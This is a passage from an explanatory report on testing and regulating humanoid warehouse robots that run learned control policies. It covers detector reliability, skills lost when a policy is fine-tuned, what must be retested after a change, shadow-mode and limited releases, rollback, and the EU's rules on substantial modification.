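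In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They argue that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee. However, the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so keeping machinery under the Act would not by itself have protected workers sooner. Their stronger point is that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the requirements over.

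### Rating a network that can be wrong

Engineers can calculate how often a relay or processor is likely to fail, but a neural network can overlook a person even when all its hardware works. This makes it hard to apply the usual reliability levels to a learned human detector.

Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour, and its only dangerous failure is missing a person. If the team applied that limit to missed people, the detector could miss at most one person in ten million. The 300 staged approaches in the example gate for a slow pilot would show only that it misses fewer than about one in 100, a limit 100,000 times less strict. A real system has several sensors and captures many images of each person, so missing someone in one image needn't be dangerous. But the team would have to show that the sensors and images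 don't all fail together, for example when someone wears a dark coat in a dark aisle.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to address the use of AI in safety functions. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI systems by whether developers can apply existing safety standards to them, need additional methods, or have no adequate method yet.

Agility Robotics, which is contributing to TS 22440, wants such work to follow two principles. Developers should first measure how well the AI performs, including how reliably the system detects the AI's own failures, and explain the remaining risk. They should then monitor deployed robots for declining performance and unanticipated conditions. Monitoring is important because the detector's test data will never include every coat, trolley and posture. But it can't replace the earlier measurement, because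 it may reveal a dangerous weakness only after a robot has failed to detect someone.

### Wait for the standard or rely on the maker's evidence?

Digit 5 may reach customers before ISO 25785-1 is finished. Those who would allow this argue that technology always develops faster than standards, so firms have to supply their own evidence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) also considers the standards far from ready, and wants companies to show how their robots learn from failures instead of giving polished demonstrations.

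Standards committees need experience to write good rules. The contact limits for collaborative arms, for instance, draw on experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure became painful. Committees have little comparable data on humanoids among workers, and robots kept behind fences can't provide much of it. Even with a finished standard, the maker would still need its own evidence of how often the robot falls under a particular control policy.

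One argument for keeping the fence until a standard exists is that workers bear the risk but can't check the maker's testing. The maker chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. A standard gives customers and inspectors a common list of hazards and a way to compare robots. Makers can also afford to wait, because fenced robots already do paid work. Ståhl and Romani come close to this position when they insist on legal guarantees first, although they don't call for fences.

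However, the publication of ISO 25785-1 would be a poor reason to take the fence down. The standard will leave installation to a later part, and a robot could meet it and still be unsafe in a crowded aisle. Barrier-free robots today mainly lack an independent check on the maker's evidence. EU law will require one from January 2027 for at least some learned safety functions, but a US employer could legally remove the fence based on the maker's assurances and its own risk assessment. In the US, the case for keeping the fence is therefore stronger than the case for removing it until an independent body has examined the robot's falls, stopping distances and failures to detect people at the site where it will work.

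## What must be tested again after a change?

Some of a robot's test results stop applying when its developers retrain the policy, install a new computer or gripper, or move the robot to another site. The team rarely has to repeat every test, but it has to repeat more after retraining than after an ordinary software fix, because nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviour has changed.

### Why retraining is not like fixing code

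When a programmer corrects ordinary code, comparing the two versions shows which lines changed, and engineers can test the functions that use them. But Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that a retrained skill "carries no changelog", so a regression (the loss of something that used to work) may appear only in the field.

Comparing the old and new weights shows that most of them have changed slightly, but not what the changes do. Suppose a team trains the policy on one reading, $o_A$, from a robot lifting a heavy tote. After one training step, the policy's command for an unrelated reading $o_B$, perhaps from a sharp turn, changes by about

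$$\Delta\pi(o_B) \approx -\eta\,J(o_B)\,J(o_A)^{\top} g.$$

Here $J(o)$ measures how strongly each weight affects the command for reading $o$, $g$ is the direction in which the command for the tote was wrong, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The command during the turn is sure to stay the same only if turning and lifting depend on separate weights, which they rarely do. Engineers can calculate the change for any given reading, but they can't list every reading the robot will receive.

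Retraining from scratch doesn't reproduce the old policy either. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, one training method's best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, depending on the random numbers used in training.

### Skills lost in fine-tuning

Developers often improve a policy by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm five tasks, one after another. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion.

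| Task, in the order learned | Policy trained on this task alone | After all five, using only new data each time | After all five, with old data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 95 |

When updated with only new data, the policy did as well on the latest task as a policy trained on that task alone. A team that tested only that task would have approved the update. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar result in simulation. Success on new tasks reached 93%, but success on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and the policy never completed six of those ten again.

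Mixing old recordings into the training data prevents most of the loss, but the amount needed varies. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping 2% of the recordings was enough. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports simulations in which two large models lost 56 to 76 percentage points on earlier tasks without old data, 10 to 20 points with 2% of it, and less than 3 points on average with 20%.

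These experiments measured how well arms completed tasks, but not how safely they worked or how well a robot walked. Old recordings also help preserve mainly the skills they contain. Recordings of successful deliveries seldom include a stumble or a hand reaching for the tote, so a policy could keep its delivery rate but get worse at responding to these events.

Fine-tuning can even remove an ability that is not usually considered a robot skill. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot movements alone cut a model's score on POPE, a test of recognising objects in images, from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a score this close to zero probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers. A team that also used such a model to report whether a person was ahead would have to test that ability separately.

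### Where each change sends the robot back

A team should repeat the steps in order, starting with the earliest one whose results depended on the changed part. Later steps can be shorter where the change could have had only a small effect.

| Change | First step to repeat | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that usually still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | Balance, load handling, behaviour near people | Motor measurements; processor timing, after a short check |
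| New onboard computer | Processor-in-the-loop | Timing, memory use, heat, message order | Motor and grip measurements |
| Compressed network | SIL with the compressed file, then processor-in-the-loop | The same as for new weights, plus timing and memory use | Motor measurements |
| New motor or gripper | Bench measurements, then SIL with a corrected simulator | Torque, grip, stopping distance, balance | Human detection, if the cameras and their view are unchanged |
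| New site | Fenced or cordoned-off trial at the site | Floor grip, lighting, radio reception, people's habits | Bench and processor tests |

New policy weights return the robot to an earlier test stage than any other change because they can alter any movement. After software-in-the-loop (SIL) tests, the robot needs a tether again, since the new policy may require more torque or react badly to a slip. The circuit that triggers a protective stop hasn't changed, but the team still has to repeat the stopping tests if the policy helps the robot stay upright during a stop.

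A new computer running the same network should give nearly the same commands, so the main thing to test again is their timing. A compressed network is a slightly different policy, so it needs tests of both its commands and their timing.

Replacing a motor with a stronger one can still make a policy perform worse. Changing the gear ratio from 10 to 12 raises the rotor's contribution to the joint's inertia by 44%, because that contribution grows with the square of the ratio. The software interface also needs a test, even if a new part such as a gripper fits perfectly. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (2026) tested three policies that receive a description of the robot's body as well as its sensor readings. When the researchers rewrote the description of an unchanged simulated robot, the policies kept only 1.44% of their performance. They lost more performance than when they controlled a robot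 that was new to them.

Simulation is a weak substitute for physical testing at a new site. The small car failed every real run in an unfamiliar room, even though it passed every software-in-the-loop (SIL) run.

### Why a recorded log cannot settle the matter

After a robot falls, engineers can feed the recorded sensor data to a revised policy and see what it commands. But *Physical AI* explains that the recording can't establish what the revised policy would have caused, because different actions would have produced different sensor readings.

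Suppose the old policy stepped left just before a fall and the new one commands a step right. The next reading in the log still comes from a robot that stepped left, so from then on the new policy receives readings from a movement it didn't command. Even if the two policies agree in 99% of cycles and their disagreements are independent, at 50 commands per second the chance that they have agreed throughout is about 60% after one second and below 1% after ten.

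Recorded sensor logs remain useful for testing software whose output doesn't affect the next sensor reading. Engineers can replay them to check whether a new person detector finds a worker the old one missed, or whether a rare image crashes the program. A new walking policy changes what the robot senses next, so to test whether it prevents an earlier fall, engineers have to recreate the situation before the fall, in simulation or with the robot on a tether, and let the policy act.

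After a change, developers should repeat the tests the robot passed as well as those it failed. *RoboEvo²* (2026) describes a system that revises a robot's skills and keeps a revision only if the robot completes the whole task and still succeeds in the earlier cases that used the edited skill. This rule is practical when skills are separate, because developers can look up which cases used each one. If a single network controls everything, every past case uses the edited weights, so developers can't narrow down the tests this way.

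### Silent running and limited release

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new policy receives live sensor data and logs its commands while the old policy controls the robot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* places this step after simulator tests and before a limited release, in which a few robots use the new policy. Full release comes only after the team has tested its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the old policy.

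Silent running tests the new policy under real lighting, clutter and processor load, but as with a log, the new policy's commands have no effect. It can also create a hazard if both networks share a computer. In the earlier timing example, the robot used up to 15 of the 20 milliseconds in each cycle. A second network taking 3.2 milliseconds could leave less than 2, and an overrun could delay the policy that is keeping the robot upright.

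*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a staged process on a simulated arm over six rounds of upgrades, some of them deliberately flawed. Silent running exposed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. With the full process, the arm completed 67.4% of tasks and no unsafe version went into use. Without checks on new versions, it completed 72.9% of tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round.

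For a limited release, *Physical AI* recommends supervised trials on a few robots that cover the range of hardware and work, while others keep running the old version for comparison. The team should examine results for each hardware version separately. Suppose 90 of 100 robots have an old gripper and 10 have a new one, all do equal work, and all drop 1% of totes. If an update cuts drops to 0.5% with the old gripper but raises them to 4% with the new one, the fleet average improves to 0.85% even though ten robots now drop four times as many totes as before.

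A limited release also reveals only fairly common faults. If five robots each work 16 hours a day for two weeks without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every 370 robot-hours.

Robot makers publish little about how they update robots in service. Agility Robotics' account of its safety work, for example, doesn't describe which robots receive a new version first or what would make the company withdraw one.

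### Going back to the old version

Rolling back means restoring the previous version after an update goes wrong. A robot can't safely switch policies while walking with a tote in its hands, so it first has to stop and put the load down. *Physical AI* then calls for restoring the complete earlier configuration, checking the calibration and running a physical test before the robot returns to work. Some firmware updates can't be reversed, and the old policy may no longer suit the site if the site has changed since that policy was released.

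Rollback also depends on someone noticing the problem. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues deliberately introduced 12 regressions. A check before release stopped all 12, although they note that its calibration nearly guaranteed this, and it also rejected 22.5% of sound updates. A detector that monitored for falling performance after release caught only 9. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after release. These results come from simulation, but they favour strict checks before release because rollback cannot undo an injury.

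### Recording what was tested

A test result is useful after a change only if the team knows exactly what it tested. *Physical AI* treats a release as a bundle that includes the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the controller settings, the firmware and the calibration. Changing any of these can invalidate earlier evidence. Singh and colleagues give the example of a complete contact-force recording that can't support a safety claim because the calibration file is missing.

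*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a record-keeping system that links each trial to the policy tested, the policy it came from, the training data and the robot's configuration. Each release record identifies the version to restore if something goes wrong, and a person must confirm each release or rollback. With such records, a team that replaces a gripper can quickly find every stopping distance it measured with the old one.

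Records also help with unintended changes. If a camera mount slips and the robot starts missing its grasps, retraining may restore the success rate by teaching the policy to compensate. The policy may then fail when a technician straightens the camera.

### When the law treats a change as a new machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification". A physical or digital change counts only if it meets all four of these conditions:

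- It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. Suppose a warehouse retrains its robot to walk faster. The robot now needs more room to stop, so the warehouse has to add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller. The warehouse would probably become the manufacturer legally, but it wouldn't have to repeat tests on a connected conveyor that the change doesn't affect. If several firms modify a complex machine, each can be responsible for its own part, though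 the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* warns that these responsibilities can be hard to separate. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt from these duties.

A maker's planned updates fall outside the definition, but its original risk assessment should address them. That is difficult for a learned policy because the maker can foresee that it will retrain the network, but not which skills the policy will lose as a result.

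The legal test for substantial modification also misses changes that call for retesting. A retrained policy that drops more totes is more dangerous, but it isn't a substantial modification if it needs no new guards or stability measures. Moving an unchanged robot to a building with a slippery floor probably isn't one either.

### How much retesting is worth the cost

*Teach and Grow* (2026) uses the term "retraining tax" for the work of rechecking a whole policy after correcting one local fault, such as trouble with a single unfamiliar container. It proposes adding new behaviour as separate skill blocks, which developers can test where they apply. This should reduce testing, but dividing up a task can hurt performance. In one simulation in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a single policy held its final position in 73.4% of the episodes that reached it. For four policies that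 took turns on a fixed schedule, the figure was 2.3%, largely because the schedule switched policies whether or not each had finished.

Everyday work can be retested in days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dropped totes from 2% to 4%, a team needs about 1,100 carries with each version. At 240 round trips a day, one robot can complete them in five days. Ruling out rare falls takes much longer. The example gate before the slow pilot required 3,000 fenced hours without a fall, which would take five robots more than five weeks at 16 hours a day, so a team that retrains every week would never finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

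Skipping those hours means assuming that the new policy falls as rarely as the old one, which is risky given the fine-tuning results. A team can more safely reuse evidence about parts that retraining doesn't change, such as a speed limiter or a human detector that runs on its own safety computer. Such parts may control most of the danger from an arm bolted to the floor, but not from a two-legged robot, which depends on the policy to stay upright. A firm that wants to run humanoids without barriers therefore has good reason to combine its improvements into a few releases a year, and to keep people beyond falling distance until each release has completed its hours.
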